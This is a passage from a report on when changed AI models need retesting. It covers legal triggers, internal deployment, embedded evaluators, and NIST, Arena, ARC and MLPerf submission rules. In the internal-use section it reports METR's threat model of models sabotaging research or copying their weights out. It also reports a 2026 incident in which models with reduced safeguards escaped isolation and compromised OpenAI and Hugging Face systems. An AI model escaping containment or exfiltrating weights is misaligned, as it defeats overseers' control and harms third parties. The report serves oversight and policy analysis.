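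Now suppose that a month before launch, the engineers add a new training method that teaches the model to check each step of its work and try again after a mistake. The method adds 30 points instead of 9, and the released model can complete 57% of the tasks. The test was accurate to within its stated error, and the developer calculated the threshold correctly. But the developer had used ten earlier updates to set its limit on later gains, and those updates used other methods.

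Gains of this size are plausible on long tasks because small changes in reliability compound over many steps, as they do with badly formatted tool calls. On a ten-step task, raising the success rate per step from about 88% to 94.5% is enough to produce such a gain.

A margin wide enough for a 30-point gain would have set the threshold at 12%, so the checkpoint's score of 22% would have triggered another test. But with a threshold that low, the developer would have to retest almost every version. It could instead keep the 15-point margin for familiar kinds of update and require a new test whenever it introduces a new training method, whatever the earlier score.

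A series of small updates can also use up a margin. Suppose the developer retests only after a gain of more than 5 points, and makes six updates that add 4 points each. If it compares each version with the one just before it, none of the updates triggers a test, but together they add 24 points. To prevent this, the developer has to compare each new version with the last one that evaluators tested in full.

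### What current rules count as a change

Anthropic's first policy set a numerical threshold for retesting a changed model, but most current documents use qualitative criteria. The documents also differ in legal force, and some require a new report rather than a new test.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has since January 2026 required developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played in them. The law does not prescribe a particular test. New York has also enacted the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027. It uses the same trigger, following amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

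The EU's AI Act binds companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, but its code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that signs the code must update its report on a model if the model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting change "materially". If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before customers get the changed model.

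Developers first wrote their frameworks voluntarily, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The table applies each trigger to three updates. Some entries are interpretations because the documents do not cover every case.

| Document | Trigger | New system prompt | Further training on the same base model | Larger thinking budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (law) | "Substantially modified" version | Probably not | Yes, if substantial | Unclear, since the weights are the same |
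| RAISE Act (law, due to take effect in January 2027) | As in SB 53 | Probably not | Yes, if substantial | Unclear |
| EU code (voluntary) | "Material" change in capabilities, tendencies or means of acting | Only if behaviour changes materially | Yes, if material; a listed example | Yes, if material; a listed example |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 (voluntary) | "Unexpectedly significant increases in capability", or a significant change in how the model is deployed | Unlikely | Yes, if the gain is unexpectedly large | Possibly |
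| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 (voluntary) | "Meaningful new capabilities" or a material rise in performance | Unlikely | Yes, if either occurs | Yes, if performance rises materially |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 (voluntary) | Release of a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report | Unlikely | Yes, if significantly more capable | Unclear |

A new system prompt rarely counts as a change under these rules. This is usually reasonable for tests of ability. For example, a line that Anthropic removed from Claude Code's system prompt had lowered scores on one evaluation by only 3%. But a prompt can also tell a model which requests to refuse, so rewriting it may invalidate a test of the safeguards even if the model is no more capable.

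Further training could trigger every rule in the table, but only if it has a large effect. A developer often can't know how large the effect is without measuring it. OpenAI's rule, for example, refers to an "unexpectedly" large gain, which a developer can't discover without looking for it. In practice, the developer has to run at least some quick tests after every round of training to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. The EU code calls for such lighter tests at set points during development.

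The rules differ most on thinking budgets. The EU code lists giving a model more computing power when it is used as an example of a possible material change. Under SB 53, a company could argue that it hasn't modified a model if the weights are the same, however long it lets the model think. The budget can greatly affect performance, as it did for the o3 preview on ARC Prize's puzzles. Developers can avoid the dispute by having evaluators test the model at the largest budget the company ever plans to offer.

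SB 53 also requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model is "substantially modified". Each company therefore writes its own definition, but outsiders can read it and compare it with what the company does. How strictly California treats these definitions may matter beyond the state, since Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance worldwide.

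One company can use two sets of definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the California and EU rules, explains that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. An update could therefore matter under one document but not the other.

The EU code also lets a company do less if a new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. A framework document from METR (2025) has a separate section for such models. The exemption saves work on minor variants, such as a smaller model made from a tested one, but the company has to show that the two models are alike. A company that relies on a few quick benchmarks may miss a new skill that those benchmarks don't measure.

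### Models in use before release

All these triggers work best when a change reaches customers, but a developer's staff may use a model long before that. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. METR argues that testing only before release treats AI like a car or a toy, which mostly endangers the buyer, even though a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company.

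METR describes several ways a model could cause harm before its public release. Thieves could steal the weights, and a test just before launch would come too late to prevent it. Employees could misuse the model in secret. The model itself could pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights out of the company, and this could begin during training. The risk of theft is also hard to reverse, because even if a company switches off its public service or stops staff from using the model, someone can steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

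METR wants developers to forecast what their models will be able to do and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It still considers testing before release probably necessary, but insufficient. Earlier testing makes it harder to choose a version, because a model in internal use may change every week. Adding a safety margin is more practical than waiting for a final version, but the margin has to allow for more training after the test.

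An incident in 2026 supports METR's concern. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models whose safeguards the company had reduced for internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

A rule that applied only at release would not have covered those models. Earlier testing alone would not have prevented the harm either, because the harm happened during a test. Developers and outside evaluators both need secure containment in place before they test a version with reduced safeguards.

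Existing law only partly covers internal use. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. Large developers must describe how they manage the risks of internal use and regularly send summaries of their assessments to the state. But they must publish a report on a new or substantially modified model only when they make the model available to others. A company could therefore use a substantially modified model internally for months without publishing a report on it.

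OpenAI's governance framework applies to models it has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around human oversight. Kwon and Casper (2026) found that some laws and bills from 2025 cover only external deployment, while others exempt research without clearly distinguishing it from everyday internal use. Even where a law covers internal models, it may be unclear which modifications count. Kwon and Casper also criticise assessments made at a single point in time, because an internal system can keep changing afterwards.

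OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* requires a model that reaches the "High" capability level to have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases, meaning evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star". Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment.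 OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

These reviews are voluntary, and OpenAI conducts them with its own employees, who work for the company that wants to launch the model. The reviews make OpenAI less likely to rely on an old test when giving staff access to a model. But OpenAI still decides which version an outside evaluator sees.

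### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside the company could see which checkpoints exist and ask for a different one. In autumn 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", and Anthropic committed to the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that the company has begun working with such evaluators. He now proposes to require this by law, along with risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and limits on how quickly AI may be used to build stronger AI.

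Anthropic has a stake in such a law because it would have to change less than a rival with no evaluators working inside it. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". That is a reason to examine a bill's details closely, but it doesn't make an evaluator who can see every version less useful.

OpenAI has started its own voluntary pilot. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The pilot has protocols for deciding the scope of the work, talking with employees, settling disputes and publishing the results.

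Whether embedding an assessor at a developer helps reveal how it chose a version depends on what the assessor may examine. An assessor with access to the list of checkpoints and their internal scores could tell whether OpenAI had sent a weaker one to another evaluator. An assessor who may examine only one named model could learn little more about the choice than someone testing that model through an API. Conversations with staff may help in either case, because an engineer is likely to know if a stronger version exists.

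External auditors could also check the choice by using the company's internal records to find out which versions were available on a given day, though being hired does not give them the right to pick a version. Leading developers agreed to hire external auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House from September 2026. Reuters lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the government has set a deadline of 31 December.

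Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal, would give outsiders a similar role. Developers would have to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of those reports and of the company's own evaluations. A reviewer could object that a developer had tested the wrong checkpoint. Without access to the right one, however, the reviewer could tell the public about the problem but not about the model's actual abilities.

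### Bills before Congress

The SAFE AI Act would give developers less choice about which models to submit for testing. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. The proposal has no legal force. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

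Testing before internal deployment would answer part of METR's objection, though a model can still be stolen or misbehave during training. The bill would also let CAISI require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Such a limit would strengthen the safety-margin argument, because its first premise would no longer rest only on a forecast. If a company had to stop and retest once a model had gained 15 points, the new training method in the earlier example could not have added 30 points unnoticed. That assumes the company measures gains often enough, with tests that capture the model's full ability.

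Two other bills would rely on independent organisations, rather than the government, to test models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Like the SAFE AI Act, both bills would let the government block dangerous models and would not override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", so California could keep its reporting rule for substantially modified models and add to it.

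Any approval or testing scheme would need to define what counts as a new model. If a licence covered a product name, a developer could keep changing the model behind it. If it covered one exact set of weights and settings, the regulator would have to review every revised prompt. A workable law would probably have to combine quick tests for routine updates with full tests for large gains in capability and new training methods.

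The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim considers this delay the Act's biggest problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol about 18 months after o1, which came out in December 2024.

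## Submission rules in face recognition tests and leaderboards

NIST and Arena continually receive new versions from developers, and both set rules on how often a developer may enter, what it may submit and which results become public. Most of these rules limit only one or two of the developer's four choices: whether to enter, which variant to submit, how far to adapt it to the test, and whether to release the same version.

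### NIST's four-month wait

In the main tracks of its face tests, NIST accepts one submission per developer every four calendar months. Grother and colleagues explain that NIST does this to save computing costs and "to limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data".

The wait makes crude forms of tuning impractical. The attack with random answers needed 100 submissions to raise a score by less than four points, and making that many would take 33 years at NIST's pace. Best-of-N selection would also be slow, since a company with ten variants would need three years to get a NIST score for each, and the early ones would be obsolete by then.

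The company can instead compare all ten variants on its own photographs and send NIST the highest-scoring one. This does little to distort NIST's score. Luck in the company's trial doesn't make a variant more likely to be lucky on different images, so only the real part of its lead should carry over.

NIST limits the rate of submissions but not the total. When NIST announced the continuing test in 2017, Biometric Update reported a minimum wait of 120 days between submissions. A developer that had submitted at every opportunity since then would have received nearly 30 sets of results. Each set includes error rates for whole datasets, particular groups of people and particular types of image, which gives a developer more to adapt to than a single score would.

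If developers adapt to quirks of NIST's test images, NIST can remove the advantage by changing the images. In summer 2025, it suspended its face and iris tests until 8 September to upgrade its computers and introduce new datasets, according to Biometric Update (2025).

The limit slows feedback to developers. A company that fixes a weakness the week after it submits has to wait almost four months to prove the fix works, and buyers see the older result in the meantime.

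For a one-off video test, NIST instead limited the total number of algorithms each developer could submit. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) describes footage from crowded places, from high platforms and from more than 300 metres away. Each developer could submit one algorithm in the first round and, after NIST sent out report cards, up to two more before the public report. The limit of three left developers little chance to tune by trial and error, although they could use the first report card to decide what to send next.

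### Named entries and published results

Under the agreement that NIST issued in 2021 for its search test, developers may not enter anonymously, and NIST publishes all the results it obtains under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives its software, so it cannot wait to see a poor score and then do so. It also cannot hide its weaker variants, because NIST publishes a result for each one it finishes testing.

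Software that runs too slowly is an exception. NIST stops the test and posts no results, though it may disclose that it received the software and that the software could not finish. Developers would find this hard to exploit because NIST checks speed before accuracy, so a developer whose software fails the speed check learns nothing about its accuracy.

Published results can still become harder to find. In 2019, Grother and colleagues explained that the main results page lists each developer's two most recent algorithms and that older reports go into an archive. A developer could move a poor score off the main page by submitting twice more, which takes eight months. Good results can leave the page in the same way, and NIST may not run an older algorithm on new images, even if it would have outperformed the developer's newer ones.

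NIST makes it hard for a developer to get extra attempts by using several accounts, as Baidu's team did on the ImageNet server. It requires a signature from someone authorised to commit the organisation, refuses mail from generic addresses such as Gmail, and expects entrants to have a "non-trivial web presence". In 2021, it also required paper originals with business cards attached. A corporate group might still enter through two subsidiaries, but NIST can reject a submission if its name does not represent the organisation that sent it.

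These rules do not require companies to enter, as Amazon's long absence showed. They may also discourage some companies, because a bad first attempt stays on record. NIST has sometimes accepted less disclosure. For a 2016 test on images of child exploitation, it allowed anonymous participation under certain conditions and gave participants interim results between rounds. Its stated aim was to help developers improve their accuracy on this task, and attracting more entrants may matter more for that aim than publishing a complete table of results.

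### Secret images of known types

NIST also limits tuning by withholding its test images. It supplies no training images, and the software may not adapt to the images it processes or contact a server. A network connection could let the software send out the test images or get help from a larger system. If NIST detects an attempt to connect, it stops all tests for that organisation, deletes all of the organisation's test reports, and may disclose the violation. Losing every report could harm a supplier more than a low score would if its customers require a NIST result.

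Developers know what types of image to expect. The test software labels images by type, such as mugshots or passport-style photographs, so that an algorithm can adjust its processing. Passport photographs follow a published international standard, and a public dataset contains a sample of mugshots. A company can therefore collect thousands of similar pictures and train on them, which will help buyers who use those types of image more than other buyers.

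### Prototypes are allowed

Even with the wait and the secret images, customers may not be able to buy the algorithms NIST tested. The 2021 agreement requires a stable program but not a commercial product, and NIST (2020) describes the algorithms in its search test as prototypes from the research laboratories of mostly commercial suppliers.

Admitting prototypes lets universities and new companies take part, and it lets a government agency find out what the technology will soon be able to do. But the buyer has to check whether its own product contains the tested algorithm. US Customs and Border Protection, for example, cited NIST's results to Congress before it had installed the tested algorithm.

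A company that advertises its result must state that NIST does not endorse the product and give the address of the test's website, but it does not have to say whether the product contains the submitted library. NIST could also require the company to name the library and its version number and to list the products that use it. This would take honest suppliers almost no effort, and if a supplier made a false statement, others could easily cite it as evidence against that supplier.

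### How current NIST's terms are

NIST's web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), last updated in April 2025, confirms the four-month limit. It adds that participation procedures stayed the same when NIST renamed the tests, and that NIST may change the limits at any time.

The rules on names, withdrawal and prototypes come from the 2021 agreement, but any later changes on the website override it. NIST's *Agreement to Participate in Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluation*, the February 2025 form for its fingerprint search test, contains very similar terms. That test allows one submission per track and starts the 120-day wait when the previous evaluation is complete, so it is slightly stricter than the face tests. The recent form is good evidence that NIST still normally uses these terms.

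Singal (2026) reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that new participants in the face search test must now first reach a minimum standard in the one-to-one test. NIST (2019) already required developers to demonstrate "high accuracy" in the one-to-one test before they could enter the search test.

The requirement saves NIST from running resource-intensive searches with poor software. It also removes some weak entrants from the search table, so the table's average overstates the industry's average performance. In this case, the missing companies are easy to identify because NIST publishes their one-to-one results under their names.

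### Arena's policy since March 2024

Arena's first written rules on unreleased models date from March 2024. Arena promised several changes in its spring 2025 reply to Singh and colleagues. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* from mid-2025, since superseded, states that developers may test several variants and promises a record of retired models. The policy of 30 April 2026 goes further in some respects.

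| Subject | Mid-2025 policy | April 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Models that can be listed | Open weights, public API or public service | The same, plus early releases on Arena under extra conditions |
| Minimum availability | Two weeks on Arena after listing | 30 days through the API after launch |
| Private variants | Several allowed, within Arena's capacity | The same |
| Score that includes votes from before release | No special label | "Preliminary" until there are enough fresh votes |
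| Data for a developer that tests privately | Rating and up to 20% of the votes | Rating and conversation data, with no stated limit |
| Data for the public | All votes behind the public leaderboard, from July 2025 | "A fraction" of the data Arena collects |

Both texts limit the leaderboard to publicly available models. If Arena applies this rule strictly, a special build like the Llama 4 version that Meta entered in 2025 cannot stay on the list. The rule also excludes research prototypes of the kind NIST accepts, so a university has to publish its model before it can have a public score.

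Arena's early-release route lets a developer publish a score shortly before launch. The developer must announce publicly that the model will be available within two weeks of the score, confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and give Arena access for at least 30 days. If the model is late or the released version differs from the tested one, Arena removes the model until it can be evaluated again.

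Removal is a mild penalty, because by the time anyone notices a difference, the launch may be over and newspapers may have printed the score. The written confirmation probably deters developers more, because a company that has signed it cannot later claim that it misread the rules. Arena does not explain how it would determine whether two versions differ.

Arena requires this written confirmation only for early releases. A developer can also test a model under a code name, release it through its own API and have the score listed as preliminary. In that case, Arena does not require the developer to confirm that it released the same version that received the earlier votes, though Arena presumably expects this. Requiring written confirmation for every score that includes votes from before release would close this gap and take one more email.

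The 30-day rule prevents a developer from launching a model, collecting a high score and withdrawing the model the following week. It does not require the model behind the API to stay unchanged. The mid-2025 policy required operators of third-party endpoints, which are services built on other companies' models, to disclose the models they used and keep the endpoint the same for as long as it was on the leaderboard. That requirement never covered developers' own endpoints, and the April 2026 policy has no equivalent.

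A developer may also choose the system prompt for a public test. The developer could tell the model to give the friendly, well-formatted answers that voters tend to like, while business customers write their own prompts and get a different style. The model would be "publicly available" in any ordinary sense because the weights would be the same, but the customers would be using a different model version from the one tested.

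### Public tests cannot stop, private ones can

Once Arena begins to test a public model, the developer cannot pause or end the test, and Arena releases the score when the test is complete. This prevents a developer from withdrawing a model that does badly in the early votes. NIST's rule on withdrawal has a similar effect but applies earlier, from when NIST receives the software.

In private tests, Arena keeps an unreleased model on the site until the rating stabilises "or until the model provider withdraws it". A cautious company can therefore test variants privately first and start the public test, with its no-stopping rule, only for one that has already done well.

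Arena's *FAQ* presents this as a benefit to the public, arguing that AI companies already try many variations privately before a release and that Arena lets ordinary users influence the choice. If a variant meets the company's criteria for release and Arena's requirements, its score goes on the leaderboard under the official name. Users get an early look at the models and their votes affect which one is released, but they never see the scores of the variants that were not chosen.

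Closed-door testing also helps leaderboard readers, because lucky results in a company's own trials do not count toward the published Arena rating, whereas votes from a private Arena test can.

Arena addresses this with the preliminary label. The "provisional" label it promised in 2025 was only for developers testing more than 10 variants at once, while the current label applies to any score that includes private votes, even if the developer tested just one variant. The broader coverage is an improvement, because best-of-N selection inflates scores with far fewer than eleven variants. But the current label shows only that a developer tested at least one variant, whereas the promised label would have shown that it tested more than ten. Arena also now requires "enough fresh votes" instead of a fixed 2,000. The policy doesn't state that Arena discards the old votes, which would remove the luck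 completely instead of diluting it.

Arena sets no fixed limit on the number of private variants beyond "our system's constraints". Under its sampling rules, every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. Up to 80,000 of every 100,000 votes could come from battles with one private variant, which is enough to rate 80 variants at 1,000 votes each.

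Arena supports itself by offering evaluations to businesses and AI developers, and a strict cap on private variants could annoy some of those customers. This commercial interest is a reason to prefer a published limit to one that Arena sets as it goes along, though it does not make Arena's arguments wrong.

### A cap, or every score in public

Singh and colleagues proposed limiting the number of private variants (for example, to three at a time) and permanently publishing every variant's score. Arena has adopted neither reform. It has become more open about other things, and since June 2025 it has kept a public list of the models it has retired from battles.

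A cap would reduce the gain from luck. The best of three equally good variants scores 0.85 standard errors too high on average, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. But the proposal only limits how many variants a developer can test "at a time", which weakens it considerably. If a rating takes a week, a developer could test three variants, withdraw them, and get through all ten in four weeks. It could also use the first week's results to train better candidates for the second, which it couldn't do if it tested all ten at once. A limit for each released product would be stronger, though a company could then argue about which variants belonged to which product.

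Publishing every score deals with the problem more directly, because readers can see how many attempts a developer made and how much the scores varied. It also protects small companies that can afford only one attempt, since a rival that made ten would have its nine lower scores shown beside its best. NIST already publishes every score, and developers still enter.

Publishing these scores has drawbacks, however, and they are greater for chatbots than for face matchers. Competitors could learn from the scores of ten unreleased variants when a launch is coming and which approaches failed. Reporters might treat a discarded experiment as a failed product. Some developers would probably stop testing on Arena and hire their own raters. Arena would lose data and perhaps income, but the leaderboard would not become less accurate, because these developers would no longer choose which variant to release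 using the same votes that Arena publishes.

Arena could avoid most of these drawbacks by waiting until a model launches and then publishing only the number of variants the developer tested before release. Competitors would learn little from this number. Readers could use it with a method like Yang and Chen's to judge whether a lead was convincing, and a developer that had tested only one variant would get credit for that. The number would be less informative than the scores, since it would not show how different the variants were or whether the developer had used early results to make later variants.

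### Hidden puzzles, product categories and first exposure

ARC Prize relies mainly on secrecy. ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version of its puzzle test, has public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. ARC Prize chose the puzzles to make the sets about equally difficult, so a model that does much better on the public set than on a hidden one has probably been tuned to the public puzzles. ARC Prize itself runs commercial models on the semi-private set, and it does not count a developer's own score on the public puzzles as a verified result.

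Semi-private puzzles could leak, because a model behind an API receives them on its developer's computers. ARC Prize reserves the private set for a contest on Kaggle, where programs run without internet access. This protects the puzzles much better, but it excludes any model whose developer won't hand over the weights. Neither set prevents a developer from choosing which unreleased version to offer, as OpenAI did with the o3 preview. To know which version was tested, readers have to rely on the version name, settings and cost that ARC Prize reports with the score.

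MLPerf, a group of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. It has long put unreleased products in separate categories. "Available" systems are ones customers can buy or rent. "Preview" systems are ones the company promises to make available soon. A third category covers research and internal systems, for which the company makes no such promise.

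A company that enters a preview system in MLPerf must later resubmit it as an available system. If it doesn't, or if the available system is slower by more than normal variation, MLPerf marks the preview result as invalid. This second measurement is stronger evidence than the written statement Arena asks for that the two versions are identical, and MLPerf can require it partly because speed is easy to measure again. NIST could adopt MLPerf's categories without excluding prototypes. The categories would not stop companies from withholding poor results, though, and MLPerf lets entrants withdraw a result during the review before publication.

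Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, set a stricter rule against tuning when it launched its SEAL leaderboards in 2024. The questions are secret, and a model can appear on a leaderboard only the first time its developer encounters them. A developer that has already run one model on the questions could have saved them from its API records, so its later models are not eligible. Developers therefore cannot use one model's score to submit a better variant to the same leaderboard.

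However, such a leaderboard goes out of date quickly. If a developer's first model scores 60 and the company releases a much better one six months later, the newer model needs new questions, which makes the two scores hard to compare. Good questions are also expensive to write. The rule suits an evaluator that can afford a steady supply of them, but it would suit NIST badly because NIST wants to track the same companies' progress over many years.

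### Which rule limits which choice

The table shows how the main rules, including the two proposals from Singh and colleagues, affect each of the four choices. A dash means little or no effect.

| Rule | Entering and publishing | Choosing a variant | Tuning for the test | Releasing the same version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST: one submission every four months | – | Slows selection by NIST score | Slows it | – |
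| NIST: all results published by name | Prevents withholding, but entry is voluntary | Reveals losing variants | – | – |
| NIST: no test images, adaptation or network access | – | – | Limits it, but image types are known | – |
| Arena: only public models listed | – | – | – | Excludes versions nobody can get |
| Arena: written confirmation | – | – | – | Requires identical versions, for early releases only |
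| Arena: no stopping a public test | Prevents withdrawal after early votes | – | – | – |
| Arena: preliminary label | – | Warns readers until fresh votes arrive | – | – |
| Arena: 30 days of access | – | – | – | Keeps a model available, possibly with changes |
| Proposal: three private variants at a time | – | Slows selection | Little effect | – |
| Proposal: every score published | Prevents withholding | Reveals losing variants | – | – |
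| ARC Prize: hidden puzzles | – | – | Limits it | – |
| MLPerf: preview category | – | – | – | Requires a new result from the product |
| SEAL: first exposure only | – | Prevents selection over repeated tests | Prevents learning from earlier scores | – |

Suppose an invented company, Halden, has ten equally good variants of a product and wants to advertise the highest score it can get. Suppose also that every evaluator accepts this kind of product and that each score has a standard error of 10 points.

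| Rules | Variants Halden can have scored in a year | Scores readers see | Must Halden sell the tested version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 3 | 3 | No |
| Arena, April 2026 | 10, if there is capacity | 1 | Yes, to be listed |
| Arena with both proposals | 10, in four batches | 10 | Yes, to be listed |
| SEAL, if Halden sends one variant | 1 | 1 | No rule of this kind |

Under NIST's rules, Halden can advertise the best of its three results, which will be about 8 points too high on average, but a buyer who looks up the company will find the other two. Under Arena's current rules, Halden tests all ten variants at once and releases the winner, and readers never learn about the other nine. The winner's score is about 15 points too high and is labeled preliminary. Once the model has as many new votes as old ones, the expected excess falls to about 8 points.

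Under both proposals, the winner's first score would still be 15 points too high, but all ten scores would be public. A reader who suspected that the variants were nearly the same could average the scores to get an estimate with a standard error of about 3 points. Under the first-exposure rule, a single variant's score has no upward bias from selection, though it may be 10 points off in either direction.

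Suppose six weeks after the launch, Halden compresses the winning model to save money and keeps selling it under the same name. NIST's rules never required it to sell the tested version. On Arena, the 30 days of guaranteed access are over, and unless Halden used the early-release route, it never had to confirm in writing that the two versions were identical.

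## Checking that two versions are the same

Halden, the invented company, kept selling its compressed model under the old name. An outsider who suspected the change would first have to decide how alike two versions must be to count as the same, then compare the version on sale with the one the evaluator tested.

The strictest standard requires every number in the weights and every line of the settings to be the same. A looser standard requires both versions to return the same answer to the same input. The loosest requires only that their performance scores differ by no more than a tolerance fixed in advance, such as 2 points.

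Language models choose words partly at random, so even a single model rarely gives the same long answer twice. "Identical outputs" therefore has to mean that both versions give each possible answer with the same probability. The table shows typical results for four kinds of difference.

| Difference between the versions | Identical files? | Identical outputs? | Equal performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
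| Same weights, saved in another file format | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same files, running on a different type of chip | Yes | Not always | Usually |
| Weights compressed from 16 bits to 8 bits each | No | No | Often |
| Same weights, new system prompt | No, if the comparison includes settings | No | Depends on the prompt |

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared Meta's Llama 3 70B with a copy compressed to 8 bits. The copy scored 77.8% on MMLU, against 78.2% for the original, and 87.5% on GSM8K, against 88.4%. If differences of up to 2 points are allowed, the copy passes the performance standard on both tests, even though its file is different. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the copy scored almost 4 points higher than the original, so whether it passes also depends on the test.

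Two copies of the same model can also give different answers. Cai and colleagues switched off random sampling and sent 100 questions to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same open models. The services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies. The researchers attribute this to differences in hardware and software, though a service might also have altered its weights.

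### NIST's validation step

NIST applies the identical-outputs standard before every face recognition test. It runs the developer's library on a set of validation images and compares the templates and similarity scores with those the developer got from the same software. According to Grother and colleagues, the templates and scores usually match exactly. If they don't, NIST emails the differences to the developer, who can send a corrected library or ask NIST to continue anyway.

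This check can catch a missing file or a library that behaves differently on NIST's computers. Grother and colleagues write that it "serves solely" that purpose, and the images need not resemble those in the real test. Both runs use the library that the developer chose to send, so the check provides no information about the product on sale. For example, it could not have shown that CBP was running an older version of NEC's software.

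A buyer could adapt the method by running the validation images through the product it bought and comparing the templates with those from the tested library. A match on a few dozen photographs would be strong evidence that the two versions are the same, since a retrained matcher would almost certainly produce different templates. The supplier would have to hand over the tested library's templates, and the product would have to let the buyer extract the ones it generates.

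### Why similar scores prove little

Suppose an evaluator gives the submitted version 500 questions and it scores 80%. After the launch, the evaluator gives the public version 500 similar questions and it scores 76%. The standard errors of the two scores are

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 1.8 points and √(0.76 × 0.24 / 500) = 1.9 points

and the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.9²), or 2.6 points. The 4-point gap is therefore only about 1.5 standard errors. Two tests of one unchanged model would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time.

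The evaluator can't conclude that the versions are the same either, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 1-point gain to a 9-point loss. The evaluator could conclude that they perform within 2 points of each other only if the whole interval lay between −2 and +2. Detecting a real 4-point loss 80% of the time takes about 1,700 questions per version, and detecting a 1-point loss that often takes about 26,000.

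Using the same questions both times makes a difference between the versions easier to detect, because the difficulty of the questions cancels out. Suppose only the submitted version is right on 40 of the 500 questions, and only the public version is right on another 20. The gap is still 4 points, but it is now 2.6 standard errors. This method requires the evaluator to have kept the result for each question, and the developer may have seen the questions in the meantime.

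Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI services, compares companies that host open models by running the same questions repeatedly. In August 2026, it launched an index (Artificial Analysis, 2026) that covers GLM-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The firm runs the official weights on its own computers as a reference and publishes the commands it used so that anyone can reproduce the setup. It then gives each host 500 tool-calling tasks three times, 250 hard reasoning questions ten times and 25 questions about long documents ten times. Its test for equal performance accounts for uncertainty in the scores.

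A host can fail such a test without having changed the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists other causes, such as limits on tools or input length. The cause may not matter to a customer, since the service performs worse either way.

Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest host could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. It could also keep its temperature setting secret, so an auditor could not tell whether a low score came from a different model or from more randomness in sampling.

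### Comparing the files

For models with public weights, anyone can use a cryptographic hash to check whether two files are identical. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long for the common SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file changes the string, and cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. An evaluator can publish the hash of the weights it tested, and a customer can check its own copy against that hash in minutes.

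The developer has to give the evaluator the weights, or at least compute the hash under supervision. A company that keeps its weights secret could still publish their hash, which would reveal almost nothing about the weights. An auditor who later gained access to the company's stored checkpoints could check which one matched the hash.

A hash cannot measure how much two files differ. Saving the same weights in another format changes the hash, just as replacing the whole model does. The evaluator also has to hash the system prompt and other settings separately. The hash of a file on disk does not show that a server is using that file, so customers of a hosted model need another method.

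### Buying access and retesting

An evaluator can buy access to a public model and repeat its test without the developer's cooperation. Arena and ARC Prize both retested public versions, and their results showed that the public versions of Llama 4 and o3 differed from the ones tested earlier.

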